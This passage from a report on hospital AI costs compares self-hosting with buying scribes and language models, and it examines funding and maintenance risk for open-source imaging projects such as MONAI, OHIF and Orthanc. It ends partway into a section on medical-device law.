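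Vaid and colleagues estimated that the scribe's operating cost averaged less than $30 per physician per month, based on AHS's bill for Snowflake, the commercial data platform on which it runs. The estimate covers the web and transcription servers, the language model's tokens and storage, but excludes development, maintenance, monitoring, cybersecurity, privacy review and quality checks. The split between users is also approximate because other AHS systems share the platform.

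One developer has done most of the maintenance since launch, with some help from existing IT staff. AHS absorbed those costs without tracking them separately, so the full cost of running the scribe is unknown. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one person puts continuity at risk, and advise similar projects to plan for shared ownership of the code.

The grant allows a rough estimate of the missing part. Half of it, $365,000 a year, comes to about $154 a month for each of the 197 pilot physicians. Added to the $30, that would put the pilot well inside the commercial price range. Spread over the 738 people using the scribe in August 2026, the same sum would be $41 a month each. The grant isn't a measured cost, because some of it probably paid for research that another hospital wouldn't need, and it may not have covered all the time AHS staff put in. But the calculation suggests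 that growth could do more than the low operating cost to make the project cheap.

The commercial prices in the comparison are also uncertain. Vaid and colleagues took their range of $99 to more than $600 from web pages by Scribeberry and Heidi Health, which both sell AI scribes. *Ambient AI gains ground but affordability lags*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives a narrower range of $200 to $600, citing the Wall Street Journal. These are monthly fees for unlimited or heavy use. The pilot physicians averaged only about 12 sessions a month over the nine months, although many joined late. Under Microsoft's 2026 session charge, 12 sessions would cost about 50 cents on top of the licence.

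The $30 is also not the price of open-source AI, because it comes from AHS's closed-source version, which shares only part of its code with the public release of Berta and still relies on proprietary models, now mainly Anthropic's Claude instead of GPT-4o. The case is good evidence that a large health system can build its own application around a commercial model and run it at low cost, but it provides no evidence about the cost of running an open-weight model on a hospital's own graphics cards.

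Other organisations have not shared the work so far either. Berta's code on GitHub had 26 bookmarks and 7 forks by October 2026, but the team had received no outside code and knew of no sustained deployment elsewhere. A hospital that adopts Berta should budget as if it will maintain the software alone.

A cheaper scribe may also take more of clinicians' time. AHS rules kept the scribe from connecting to the health record, so physicians copy each note across by hand. Assuming 20 seconds per note, copying takes about 139 hours a month across 25,000 sessions. In the pilot survey, which had a low response rate, physicians reported a median saving of 16 to 30 minutes per shift but rated documentation quality lowest of everything they were asked about. Vaid and colleagues caution that the extra editing and errors from worse notes could cancel the savings.

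### Local and paid models for billing text at Michigan

Hosting looks better where the volume is large and the task is narrow. Burns, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle*, studied one such task at the University of Michigan, deciding whether a clinic note called for a billing code for heart failure or for chronic kidney disease. Michigan already ran its own small model for each condition. Its developers had built both on Clinical-BigBird, a language model for medical text, using about 95,000 of the hospital's notes for heart failure and 150,000 for kidney disease. Burns and colleagues compared these models with GPT-4, which worked from long instructions they had refined over several rounds.

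| | Local model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease: agreement with human coders | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| Heart failure: agreement with human coders | 94.7% | 75.4% |
| Time for about 2,000 kidney disease notes | 2 minutes | 4 hours |
| Time for about 1,900 heart failure notes | 2 minutes | 6 hours |

The local models had an advantage because the test notes came from the dataset Michigan used to develop them. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model might well close the accuracy gap. The cost argument is less dated because it depends on the number of calls.

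Michigan's billing software runs each note through a separate model for every group of billing codes. In the largest billing area, about 2,200 notes a day and 1,000 groups meant 2.2 million calls a day. With a commercial model, each call would send about 3,365 tokens and get 100 back. At GPT-4.1's August 2025 prices of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, each call would cost three-quarters of a cent, and a year of working days would cost about $4.2 million. The total for all four billing areas was $4.6 million. With the cheapest OpenAI model at its discounted batch rate, the total was $115,000, one-fortieth as much, but it's far from clear that this model would have been accurate enough.

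Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would run a commercial model quite this way. They suggest first sorting notes by surgical specialty, so that each note goes only to the relevant models. Asking several questions at once would also cut the cost, but they cite evidence that accuracy falls as the number of questions grows, even in larger models at around 50 questions.

Burns and colleagues didn't measure what Michigan had spent on its own models, but they give typical figures of more than $100,000 a year for a single specialist, more than $200,000 for a server with graphics cards, and up to about $40 an hour to rent one in the cloud. Vendors charge $10,000 to $100,000 a year per product. They concluded that buying might be much cheaper than developing a language model in-house, but that centres with enough resources might for now prefer smaller local models for specific tasks.

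At low volumes, running costs barely matter. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, priced the labelling of 2,923 CT reports on pulmonary embolism at Heidelberg. Open-weight models used €1.60 of electricity on average, proprietary ones cost €7.40 in token charges, and radiologists would have cost about €1,230. The €5.80 difference between the two types of model would pay for only a few minutes of an engineer's time. The study left out hardware, development and maintenance. A department with a one-off job of this size can choose between open and proprietary models on privacy or accuracy.

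### The staff behind a purchased scribe

Buying a scribe takes staff as well. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to Dragon Copilot on a single day in January 2025, after trying it with a smaller group for eight months. Its launch team had ten people: the chief medical information officer, a project manager, two analysts, three people who help clinicians use the electronic health record, a trainer, a data developer and a clinical informatics fellow.

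Wright and colleagues don't say how much of their time the ten team members spent on the scribe, so the team's yearly cost can't be calculated. The load was modest once the scribe was running, with 34 help desk requests about it in the first three months of the year.

By the end of March, 1,223 clinicians had used the scribe. Vanderbilt's organisation-wide licence had no added cost per user, which made it easy to offer the tool to everyone. But the fee per person who used it was about twice the fee per person with access. A hospital comparing such a licence with its own tool should divide each cost by the number of people it expects to use that tool.

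Vanderbilt recovered about 40% of the total cost by ending contracts for remote human scribes and relying less on in-person ones. These savings are a good reason to adopt an AI scribe, but not to buy one rather than host it, because a hospital would save about the same with any AI scribe that worked equally well.

### How many users it takes to break even

The costs of hosting and buying have different shapes. Hosting has a high fixed cost and a low cost for each extra user, and buying usually has the reverse. If *N* is the number of users, hosting costs *F* + 12*vN* a year, where *F* is the yearly fixed cost and *v* the monthly running cost per user. Buying costs *G* + 12*pN*, where *G* is the fixed cost that remains with the hospital and *p* the vendor's monthly price per user. The two are equal when:

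*N* = (*F* − *G*) ÷ (12 × (*p* − *v*))

With more users than this, hosting is cheaper.

The staffing figures below are assumptions, and a hospital should replace them with its own. Suppose a full-time specialist costs $150,000 a year with benefits, hosting takes three specialists, and managing a purchased product takes one. Then *F* is $450,000 and *G* is $150,000. The example uses Alberta's $30 for *v*. If a vendor charges $99, hosting saves the hospital $69 per user per month, or $828 a year, so it needs 363 users to recover the extra $300,000 in fixed costs. The second row shows the result if hosting takes five specialists instead of three.

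| Yearly fixed cost of hosting | Users needed if the vendor charges $99 | Users needed if the vendor charges $300 |
|---|---|---|
| $450,000 | 363 | 93 |
| $750,000 | 725 | 186 |

The number of users needed to justify hosting varies almost eightfold across the table, though none of the assumptions is extreme. On these assumptions, the 197 physicians in Alberta's pilot would have been enough to justify hosting over buying a $300 product, but not a $99 one. The 738 people using the scribe in August 2026 would have been enough in every case, though only just in the one least favorable to hosting.

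The example leaves out the cost of building the tool. Alberta's 13 person-months would cost $162,500 at the assumed salary. Spread over three years, that adds about $54,000 a year to *F* and raises the figures in the first row to 428 and 110. A hospital that starts from published code would spend less on building, but it would still have to connect and test the software. The cost of any hardware a hospital buys also belongs in *F*, divided by the number of years the hardware will last.

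The formula also assumes that the two tools are equally good, but a difference in quality can easily matter more than everything else in it. If a clinician's time costs $100 an hour (again an assumption) and each note from one scribe takes a minute longer to edit than a note from the other, 100 notes a month cost an extra $167, more than double the $69 difference in price. A hospital should measure the editing time for both tools during its trial before relying on a break-even figure.

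### Idle hardware

Graphics cards cost about the same whether anyone uses them or not, so the cost of each note depends on how busy they are. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured this on Nvidia H100 cards rented at $6.98 an hour each. The cost per million output tokens is the hourly price divided by the millions of tokens the card produces in an hour. At full load, a card running the small Llama 3.1 8B model produced 6,238 tokens a second, or $0.31 per million. With one request a second, it produced about 255 tokens a second, and the cost rose to $7.60 per million. Across all the models Patil tested, the cost ranged from $0.21 to $15.25 per million. The most expensive case, Mixtral 8x7B at one request a second, cost slightly more than the $15 list price for output from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

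Alberta's scribe handles 25,000 sessions a month, which is about one every 107 seconds, or about one every 24 seconds if they all fall within office hours. Unless each session triggers many requests, Patil's lightest load was far heavier than the whole province's scribe would put on a card.

At $6.98 an hour, one card costs about $5,000 a month. That is 20 cents per session at 25,000 sessions a month, but a hospital with 1,000 sessions would pay $5 for each. At either volume, a hospital would in practice need more than one card, for speech recognition and as a spare. Patil's price also assumes that someone else rents the other card in the same machine, and the price doubles if nobody does.

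Published estimates often overlook idle time. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* assumes that its single-card system processes 120 million tokens a month, which would take 176 hours at full speed. Patil criticises the method for this assumption. *Intelligent documentation in medical education* prices a local server at $0.35 an hour and converts this into a cost per second of processing, which is fair only if other work fills the rest of the day. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) accounts for volume. An RTX 5090, a high-end consumer card, would pay for itself in less than a year at 30 million tokens a day, but at 1 million it would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, by which time the card would be long obsolete.

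Idle servers also use electricity, but this costs little. Magdeburg's university hospital in Germany runs an open-weight Llama model on one H100 for its staff. Of the 1,484 employees it was intended for, 322 had registered when Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues surveyed them for *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (2026). The server draws about 900 watts when idle and nearly 1,500 when busy. A year of idling uses around 8,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $1,500 at typical US prices, or about 1% of one specialist's salary in the example above.

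A hospital can reduce the waste by using the same cards for several tasks, such as drafting notes by day and labelling old reports overnight, or by sharing a server with other hospitals. It can also host only the application and pay for a commercial model by the token, as Alberta and Duke do. It then pays for the model only when someone uses it, but gives up the fixed model version and full control over data that come with holding the weights.

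### Falling usage prices

Duke's experience shows how quickly token charges can change. Scout's 80,465 tasks between September 2025 and early August 2026 cost an estimated $130,898 in model fees. The median task cost $1.35 in February, $0.27 in the first week of August and $0.09 in the 30 days to 23 September. Shorter search windows explain part of the fall. Yeh and colleagues also report that token prices for the leading models Scout used have fallen by more than 70% since Scout was first deployed.

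The total bill still rose for much of that time, because use grew faster than the cost per task fell. Monthly tasks increased about tenfold between February and July, and weekly spending peaked at $11,926 in late July, at the old token prices. The fifth of users who ran the most tasks per active day accounted for 60.5% of the cost. A hospital that budgets from a small pilot could therefore greatly overestimate its costs if the participants are enthusiasts, or greatly underestimate them if they rarely use the tool.

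Cheaper tokens lower *v* for a hospital whose own application calls a commercial model, and may lower *p* if vendors pass the saving on, so they don't inherently favour hosting or buying. A hospital that has just spent $200,000 on a server loses out, because its cost is fixed while the alternative gets cheaper.

A fall in vendors' prices can make hosting no longer worth its cost. With the first set of assumptions, a drop from $99 to $60 a month raises the break-even point from 363 users to 834. If the vendor's price falls to the hospital's own running cost of $30, hosting never pays for itself, however many people use it. Prices can also rise, and Vaid and colleagues list protection from vendors' increases as a benefit of open-source software. That protection is real, but its value is hard to estimate. The safest course is probably to avoid long commitments by signing short contracts with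 vendors, renting hardware until the load is steady, and designing workflows that let the hospital swap one model for another, as Alberta did when it moved from GPT-4o to Claude by changing a setting.

### Why small hospitals pay more per user

Most of the work of hosting is the same for small and large hospitals. A server for 50 doctors needs the same security patches as one for 2,000, and somebody has to be available when it fails. The table divides the assumed fixed costs ($450,000 for hosting and $150,000 for buying) among different numbers of users and adds the monthly cost per user.

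| Users | Hosting, per user per month | Buying at $99 | Buying at $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $780 | $349 | $550 |
| 500 | $105 | $124 | $325 |
| 2,000 | $49 | $105 | $306 |

In practice, a hospital with 50 users wouldn't employ three specialists for one scribe, and it could probably manage a purchased product with a fraction of one person. Staffing is easier to cut when the hospital buys, because a part-time analyst can look after a vendor's contract, whereas a self-hosted clinical system that depends on one part-time engineer has no cover when that person is ill or leaves. Small hospitals also have less bargaining power, so they may pay closer to the top of the vendor's price range.

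Vaid and colleagues point out in their earlier account of Berta that a technically inclined physician could run a personal copy for $0 a month on a computer they already own. That figure may be right for the software, but it leaves out the physician's own time and the privacy and security review that the employer would still have to do.

Natarajan et al. and Burns et al. both conclude that in-house AI is out of reach for many safety-net hospitals, which treat large numbers of poor and uninsured patients. The hospitals that would benefit most from avoiding a $300 subscription are therefore often the least able to host their own AI. Hosting is likely to make financial sense for them only if a larger system or a group of hospitals runs the service and spreads the fixed cost, or if the tool is simple enough to run on a machine they already maintain.

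## Checking who maintains the software and who pays them

A hospital that hosts open-source software pays its own staff, but it also relies on upstream maintainers whom it usually doesn't pay. If they stop work, the hospital must fix faults itself, find someone else to do it or replace the tool. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tells federal agencies to choose actively maintained projects and replace any that reach the end of support, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*. A proprietary vendor can also fail or drop a product, but a buyer rarely sees the vendor's staffing or accounts. Open-source projects do most of their work in public, so a hospital can check a project before adopting it and again every year.

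### A checklist from public records

Most open projects keep their code in a public repository, often on the website GitHub. The repository records every change to the code (a commit), every proposed change (a pull request) and every reported fault or request (an issue). A hospital can use these records, the licence and a few searches to complete the list below without asking anyone.

| What to check | Where to look | What it can hide |
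|---|---|---|
| Active maintainers in the past year | Commit history | Bots and duplicate accounts inflate the count; people who only review changes don't appear |
| Share of changes by the top one or two people | Contributor statistics | Lifetime shares include people who have left |
| Release dates | Release notes | Test builds can look like releases; a slow pace may mean the software is finished |
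| Time to fix reported faults | Issue tracker | Averages leave out faults that are still open |
| Owner of the copyright and name | Licence file, trademark registers | Notices go out of date |
| Who decides | Governance page | A broad board may sit above a small group from one employer |
| Who pays | Grant databases, donation pages | Employers' staff time rarely appears |

Hospitals use projects such as MONAI, a toolkit for building and running imaging AI; OHIF, an image viewer that runs in a web browser; and Orthanc, an image server. The PACS-AI platform depends on OHIF and Orthanc.

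MONAI has fewer human contributors than the total listed in its repository statistics. Ecosyste.ms' *monai*, a page of statistics drawn from the project's repository, lists 224 contributors to the core code by about mid-2025, 58 of whom had contributed in the previous year. Three of the 30 most active are bots, with 118 commits between them, and one person seems to appear twice under the same first name.

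The work is also more concentrated than the headcount suggests. Two people, Wenqi Li and Nic Ma, made 1,534 of MONAI's 3,215 commits, or 48%. Ecosyste.ms subtracts the top contributor's share of commits from one, so a higher score means the work is more evenly spread. Li made 824 commits, or 26%, which gives MONAI a score of 0.74. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, instead identifies the smallest group of people who made at least 51% of contributions, which for MONAI is three people.

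However, lifetime shares may not reflect who maintains the software now. Project MONAI's *The community behind medical imaging AI* now lists Li as an emeritus founding member, so the largest contributor in the statistics no longer helps to lead the project. In the latest year covered, the most active person made 37% of the commits, a larger share than the lifetime figure. That year had only 197 commits, compared with an average of more than 500 a year since the project began. The toolkit may have matured or the work may have slowed, and a hospital would have to read some of the recent changes to find out which.

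Release counts also need careful interpretation. OHIF had 1,953 version labels in its repository by May 2025, or about one every two days since 2015, because the project labels every test build. Its stable releases, the ones a hospital should install, come out every four to six months.

Average repair times tend to make a project look better maintained than it is. MONAI took five months on average to close an issue over its whole life, but only 24 days in the latest year covered. Some of that improvement probably isn't real, because a recent issue that will take two years to close isn't in the average yet. Maintainers can also close an issue without fixing it, for example because nobody has replied. Reading what happened to five or ten serious faults is more informative. The three security advisories in Project MONAI's *What's new in 1.5.1* would be a good place to start.

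Orthanc's developers work on a server at UCLouvain, a Belgian university, and the project's GitHub repository is only a mirror. The mirror has 35 stars, no issues and no releases, according to Ecosyste.ms, so anyone who checked only GitHub could wrongly conclude that the project was nearly dead.

A hospital should check activity on the exact components it plans to run, because some parts of a project may be much less active than others. MONAI Deploy, for example, is the part of MONAI that connects models to a hospital's systems. In about 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / project-monai / monai-deploy issue stats* recorded one new issue and three pull requests in a year for its main repository, while MONAI's core code received hundreds. Much of MONAI Deploy's code sits in other repositories, so these figures don't prove neglect.

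Some services combine all these measures into one health score, which saves time but can be hard to interpret. The Linux Foundation's *O-RAN AI/ML Framework*, a page about a telecoms project, gives a score of 27 out of 100, labelled "critical", but also lists the project's status as "active", which it explains as consistent commits and responsive maintainers. A hospital is better off with the separate figures.

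### MONAI, OHIF and Orthanc on the checklist

| | MONAI | OHIF | Orthanc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors of code | 224 (mid-2025) | 143 (May 2025) | Needs a count on UCLouvain's server |
| Top person's share of commits | 26% | 20% | Needs the same count |
| Recent releases | June 2025, January 2026, June 2026 | April 2025, August 2025, February 2026 | December 2024, June 2025, April 2026 |
| Average time to close an issue | 24 days (year to mid-2025) | About 2 months (about 2024) | No comparable figure |
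| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT | GPL, version 3 or later |
| Leading organisations | NVIDIA, King's College London | Massachusetts General Hospital, Radical Imaging | Orthanc Team, UCLouvain |
| Main source of money | Employers' staff time | US research grants | Paid services, a university post, donations |

MONAI, OHIF and Orthanc all released new versions in 2026. Project MONAI (2026) published version 1.5.2 in January and version 1.6.0 in June. OHIF's *Release Notes* date its latest stable version to February 2026, and Wikipedia's *Orthanc (server)* dates Orthanc 1.12.11 to 14 April 2026. OHIF's contributor figures and the older estimate of how long it takes to close issues both come from Ecosyste.ms. The repair times for MONAI and OHIF cover different years, so they don't show that MONAI is faster.

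NVIDIA, which makes the graphics cards that most AI runs on, started MONAI with King's College London. More than 30 institutions now take part, and an advisory board drawn from universities, hospitals and companies sets the direction, but fewer organisations hold day-to-day control. Project MONAI's *Working Groups* lists three leaders for the committee responsible for the core code, two from NVIDIA and one from King's. NVIDIA employs 7 of the 19 people who lead working groups, and no other organisation has more than two. NVIDIA also employs the chair of the advisory board.

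A hospital that uses MONAI therefore depends heavily on one company, NVIDIA, which has kept the project open so far. A project leader told Computer Vision News (2025) that MONAI's bylaws commit it to remaining open source and free to everyone. Although the bylaws can protect the licence, they can't oblige NVIDIA to keep paying engineers to work on the project.

Massachusetts General Hospital's radiology department and Radical Imaging, a software firm, launched the OHIF viewer in 2015. OHIF's *About* attributes its funding mainly to research grants to the hospital, with further support from the radiology department, unpaid work by Radical Imaging and joint projects with companies. Both founders disclosed commercial ties in Kadoury and colleagues' account of PACS-AI. Gordon Harris, who leads the grants at Massachusetts General, co-founded the company Yunu, and Rob Lewis owns Radical Imaging.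 These ties may make the viewer safer to adopt, because firms that build products on it need someone to maintain it. A hospital may want to consider whether the ties also affect whose requests come first, but they aren't a reason to avoid the viewer.

Orthanc has had the least settled history. Sébastien Jodogne began it in 2011 at the University Hospital of Liège. In 2015 he, Alain Mazy and others founded a company, Osimis, to sell services and certified versions to hospitals. Jodogne and Mazy left Osimis in 2021. Jodogne became a professor at UCLouvain, where he still develops Orthanc for research and teaching. Mazy and Benoît Crickboom founded Orthanc Team in 2022 to maintain the server and install it for clinics.

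Orthanc's public notices differ on who owns its copyright. Its website names the Liège hospital, Osimis and UCLouvain as joint owners, but in May 2024 Jodogne recorded in Orthanc's change history that Orthanc Team had replaced Osimis. A hospital can keep using the published versions under the GPL whoever owns the copyright. Ownership matters if somebody wants to move future versions to a closed licence, as the owner of Mirth Connect, a tool for linking hospital systems, did in 2025. All of Orthanc's joint owners would normally have to agree to such a change. The Apache and MIT licences offer less protection because they let any company build a closed product on MONAI or OHIF, although the versions already published stay open.

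Someone who forks a project can usually keep the code but not the trademarked name, so the owner of the name has a considerable advantage in keeping users.

### How maintenance gets paid for

Research grants pay for most of OHIF. The National Cancer Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), first funded it from September 2015 to August 2020. The current grant, U24CA258511, runs from May 2023 to April 2028. It began with $769,671, and by July 2025 the total had reached $2,410,988, according to HigherGov's *U24CA258511*. That is about $800,000 a year, including $798,702 for fiscal 2024. Harris also leads a second NIH grant that supports OHIF, 1R03LM014994. The OHIF repository still lists only the grant that ended in 2020, so a grant database is a better place for a hospital to check current funding.

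OHIF's *Get Support* lists what the grants pay for, including bug fixes, a community forum and office hours with Radical Imaging's developers. Customisation and help with integration are separate services. A hospital that uses the viewer therefore benefits from US cancer research funding without applying for it.

Grants end on a fixed date, whether or not anyone still depends on the software. OHIF's *Funding History* shows a gap of more than two and a half years between the two large cancer grants. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, filled part of it with a maintenance grant from December 2020 to December 2021 and another starting in September 2022. That left about eight months in 2022 when OHIF's only listed grant was for training and mentoring new contributors. The founders presumably kept the viewer going with their own money and labour.

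The next gap could come in 2028. The programme that awarded OHIF's grant is unusual in paying explicitly for upkeep, but it makes few awards. In NIH's latest call for the programme, *Sustained Support for Informatics Technologies for Cancer Research and Management*, the National Cancer Institute planned to spend $1.8 million on two awards in fiscal 2027, each limited to $600,000 a year before overheads. NIH had planned two awards totalling $2.25 million for fiscal 2022, with no limit on each, and one award of $1.13 million for fiscal 2025.

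Applicants must also show that their software has helped cancer research, so heavy use in routine care wouldn't be enough. NIH no longer funds projects that pass money to foreign partners, except under calls meant for international work, which makes it harder to pay a team spread over several countries. In July 2026, NIH forecast another call for cancer software, so OHIF has at least one possible route to renewal.

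MONAI relies mostly on a corporate sponsor, NVIDIA. The company's motive is fairly clear, because MONAI encourages people to do work that needs graphics cards. NVIDIA also sells packaged software alongside the free toolkit. In 2024 it announced a new version of MONAI together with commercial packages of two imaging models. A sponsor like this can pay skilled engineers for years without anyone applying for grants, but it could also change its plans. If NVIDIA reassigned its staff, MONAI would lose two of the three leaders of its core code at once.

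A foundation with members spreads that risk over several companies. PyTorch, on which both MONAI and TotalSegmentator depend, belongs to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, and member companies pay fees to support it. Large technology firms need PyTorch for their own products, so hospitals can be fairly confident that someone will maintain it. But members pay for what they need themselves, and software that only hospitals use has fewer rich companies to call on. (OHIF is called a foundation, but it lives mainly on grants to one hospital.)

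Companies can also sell support for free software, as Orthanc Team does and Osimis did. The hospital gets someone to call when the server fails, and part of its fee may support the maintainers. However, customers tend to pay for installation and custom features rather than for maintaining the shared code, and a small company can close.

Governments sometimes pay directly. The AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, which has UK government funding, built a platform called AIDE that lets hospitals run many models and monitor them. NVIDIA's *Deploying AI Models at Scale with an Operating System for Smart Hospitals* describes how the centre built it on MONAI Deploy. Public programmes can pay for work that no single hospital would take on, but they depend on political priorities, and money for a new platform may not fund the upstream code it is built on.

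The last source is hospital staff time. Employees of the Mayo Clinic and of Guy's and St Thomas' in London help lead MONAI's deployment group, alongside an NVIDIA employee. The hospital employees know what hospitals need, and that knowledge is hard to buy elsewhere. Their time is also the easiest source to lose, because a manager with a staffing problem can move them to other work without cancelling a contract. Alberta runs the same risk by relying on one developer for its scribe.

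### What happened when money ran out

Since 2024, Orthanc has lost its main donor and a company, Osimis, which ceased operations that year. By then the two founders who knew the code best had been working elsewhere for about three years, and the GPL let them keep working on the same software. Hospitals that had bought Osimis's certified products lost their supplier, but they could keep running the server and hire someone else to maintain it.

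Orthanc Team collects donations through Open Collective, a website that publishes each project's accounts. According to Open Collective's *Orthanc*, donations had averaged €4,000 a month for three years, with 75% coming from a single donor that had recently stopped giving. The accounts show that one company, CH Studio, had given $132,659 of the $174,103 raised since 2022, or about 76%.

In spring 2026 Orthanc's donation balance was $2,185. The maintenance payment in March was €1,000, a quarter of the earlier monthly average, and the balance would have covered fewer than two more such payments. Two new donors had given $5,000 each since November 2025. Losing three-quarters of its donations didn't stop development, and Orthanc released a new version in April. This is probably because the maintainers have other income from UCLouvain and from Orthanc Team's customers. It is harder to say what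 they would have done with the missing money.

There is little evidence about other health software. HHS, the US health department, lists the grants it has terminated since February 2025, but gives only basic details such as the recipient, title and date. It doesn't identify which grants paid for software, so nobody can count the affected projects from the list alone. OHIF's main grant was still active in July 2025, and Kadoury and colleagues named it as current support in August 2026. It is also unclear how the 2025 cuts in US foreign aid have affected record systems in poorer countries. This lack of evidence isn't reassuring, because software often keeps running for months or years after people stop maintaining it.

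### Open projects can outlive suppliers, but free users can starve them

Orthanc supports both sides of the argument about open source. Defenders of open source point out that when a proprietary vendor closes, customers may lose the right or the ability to change the software they depend on. When Osimis closed, Orthanc kept its licence, code and maintainers. A widely used project also has many people who would want to rescue it. Jodogne (2026), in *Orthanc*, reports that several companies now offer professional support, and that some hospitals with few resources use the server as their main image archive.

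Critics reply that most of those users pay nothing. No hospital is named among Orthanc's listed top donors. Carpl.AI, which sells a proprietary platform for running imaging AI, has given $2,259 since February 2022. The project asks clinics and software companies for $150 a month, or $1,800 a year. At that rate, 32 sponsors would restore the old average of €4,000 a month, but the project has struggled to find them even though hospitals around the world use its software.

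A hospital can keep using open-source software after it stops paying towards maintenance, whereas a proprietary vendor can cut off a customer that doesn't renew its licence. Each hospital using open-source software therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay. The argument that open-source software can survive the loss of its maintainers is strongest for widely used software with an active community. It is much weaker for a small tool with one maintainer, because the licence gives others the right to continue the work but nobody may be willing to do it.

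Hospitals can reduce the problem by agreeing to share the cost. Suppose 20 hospitals depend on a project and want two full-time maintainers, at an assumed $150,000 a year each. The total is $300,000 a year, so each hospital pays $15,000, a tenth of what it would spend on a specialist of its own. The table shows what happens if some hospitals leave.

| Hospitals still paying | Yearly bill each, to keep two maintainers | Maintainers the group can afford at $15,000 each |
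|---|---|---|
| 20 | $15,000 | 2 |
| 10 | $30,000 | 1 |
| 5 | $60,000 | Half of one person's time |

If half the hospitals stop paying, the rest must pay $30,000 each or dismiss one maintainer. Either choice may drive more hospitals out, because those that remain will pay more for the same service or the same for a worse service. Paying $30,000 still costs far less than hiring a specialist, so a hospital that needs the software should stay. But each hospital can stop paying and hope that the other nine will continue.

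A contract can slow the decline by requiring a year's notice before a member leaves, which gives the others time to recruit replacements. The group could also build a reserve. Six months of salaries would be $150,000, or a single payment of $7,500 from each of the 20 hospitals. Paying members could get something free users don't, such as a guaranteed response time or a vote on what the maintainers do next. A flat fee is hard on small hospitals, so the group might charge by number of beds or scans.

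The same arithmetic shows how much outside funding hospitals receive without noticing. Replacing OHIF's main NIH grant would take about 54 hospitals paying $15,000 each. Four could replace the donations Orthanc used to receive, which were worth roughly $56,000 a year at the March 2026 exchange rate and paid for little more than a third of one maintainer at the assumed salary.

Hospitals that can't contribute money can still help maintain the software. CISA encourages agencies to send their bug reports, fixes and documentation back to the projects they use. This also saves the hospital work, because once the project's maintainers accept a fix, the hospital no longer has to reapply it after every update.

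### Open-weight models depend on a few laboratories

Most of this checklist doesn't work for an open-weight model. The weights are a finished product with no history of small repairs, and outsiders usually can't correct a fault in them and send back the fix. They can train the model further, but that creates a new version for a particular use and does little to improve the original. The important question is whether the laboratory will release a successor, and on what terms.

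A hospital can keep running a downloaded model after its maker closes, if the licence allows it. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss use the Apache 2.0 licence, whose permissions last as long as the user complies with its terms. Google's terms for MedGemma, however, can require a user to delete its copies. The hospital should store the weights and the licence text together on the day it downloads them.

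Few organisations can afford to train new models. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a modern model needs thousands of graphics processors for weeks or months, huge datasets and an experienced engineering team. Volunteers with ordinary computers could take over Orthanc, but not the development of a leading language model. Even with the weights, they couldn't repeat the training, because laboratories often withhold the data and many of the methods. Tan and colleagues also warn that companies such as Meta can stop releasing models or tighten the terms of later ones at any time.

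Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot (Kimi). US export controls restrict these companies' access to the most advanced AI chips. Training needs many chips, so tighter controls could delay new models or lead the companies to build smaller ones. They could also leave less computing power for testing each model before release. The companies may offset some of this with more efficient training, so the length of any delay is uncertain.

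Slower releases of open models would matter little to a hospital whose current open model is good enough, and would give it fewer upgrades to test. But a business case that depends on an open model that doesn't exist yet would be risky.

Tan and colleagues argue that governments should pay for open models as public infrastructure, including the computing needed to run them. There are precedents in the BigScience project, which trained its BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer, and in European programmes that have supported models for several languages. But Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Europe split its resources among so many projects that none had enough computing power to build a leading model. Public funding might eventually give hospitals a more dependable source of models, but for now they still rely on a few companies.

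CISA recommends that organisations treat a model as proprietary software of incomplete provenance, with stricter risk controls, if they can't learn enough about its training. Because the laboratories are secretive about training data, a hospital following this advice would treat many models that people call open as proprietary when assessing their risk.

Hospitals can't influence the release plans of DeepSeek or Meta, but they can avoid depending on either. The cheapest precaution is to keep the test cases from the original comparison and run them once a year on a model from a second laboratory, preferably in another country. If the first laboratory stops releasing models or changes its terms, the hospital will already know how well the replacement performs on its own patients.

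## The legal duties a hospital takes on

Open-source maintainers usually disclaim liability for their software, and many never intended it for patient care. A hospital that uses it for care can legally become its manufacturer and take on duties that a vendor would otherwise have. In most cases, this depends on whether the intended use makes the software a medical device and whether the hospital has made, modified or repurposed it.

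### Medical purpose and manufacture

Software counts as a medical device if its intended purpose is medical. British regulations, for example, cover software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, and the EU definition is similar. A tool that recommends when a patient should return after polyp removal would be covered, but Michigan's models for billing codes probably would not, because assigning a code is an administrative job. Scribes are harder to classify, because turning speech into text is hardly a medical purpose but suggesting a diagnosis is. A hospital that approved a scribe only for transcription should therefore check the tool's status again if it turns on diagnostic suggestions.

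A hospital can manufacture a device without writing any code. Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), manufacturing includes building a device from parts, combining products into a new device and modifying an existing device to create a new one. The group is made up of representatives of all EU member states, but its guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, from the British medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), also counts assigning a medical purpose to a product not yet approved as a medical device.

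Suppose a hospital installs TotalSegmentator, which its makers say is not a medical device, to measure livers in old scans for a study. The device rules don't apply to that research. Later the surgeons ask to see the volumes before deciding how much of a patient's liver to remove. If the hospital agrees, it gives the software a medical purpose. MDCG's reasoning about research-only products implies that the hospital now has an in-house device, even though nobody has changed the code.

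The table follows the same model through other uses. A CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements.

| What the hospital does with the model | Likely position in the EU |
|---|---|
| Measures old scans for research only | Outside the device rules |
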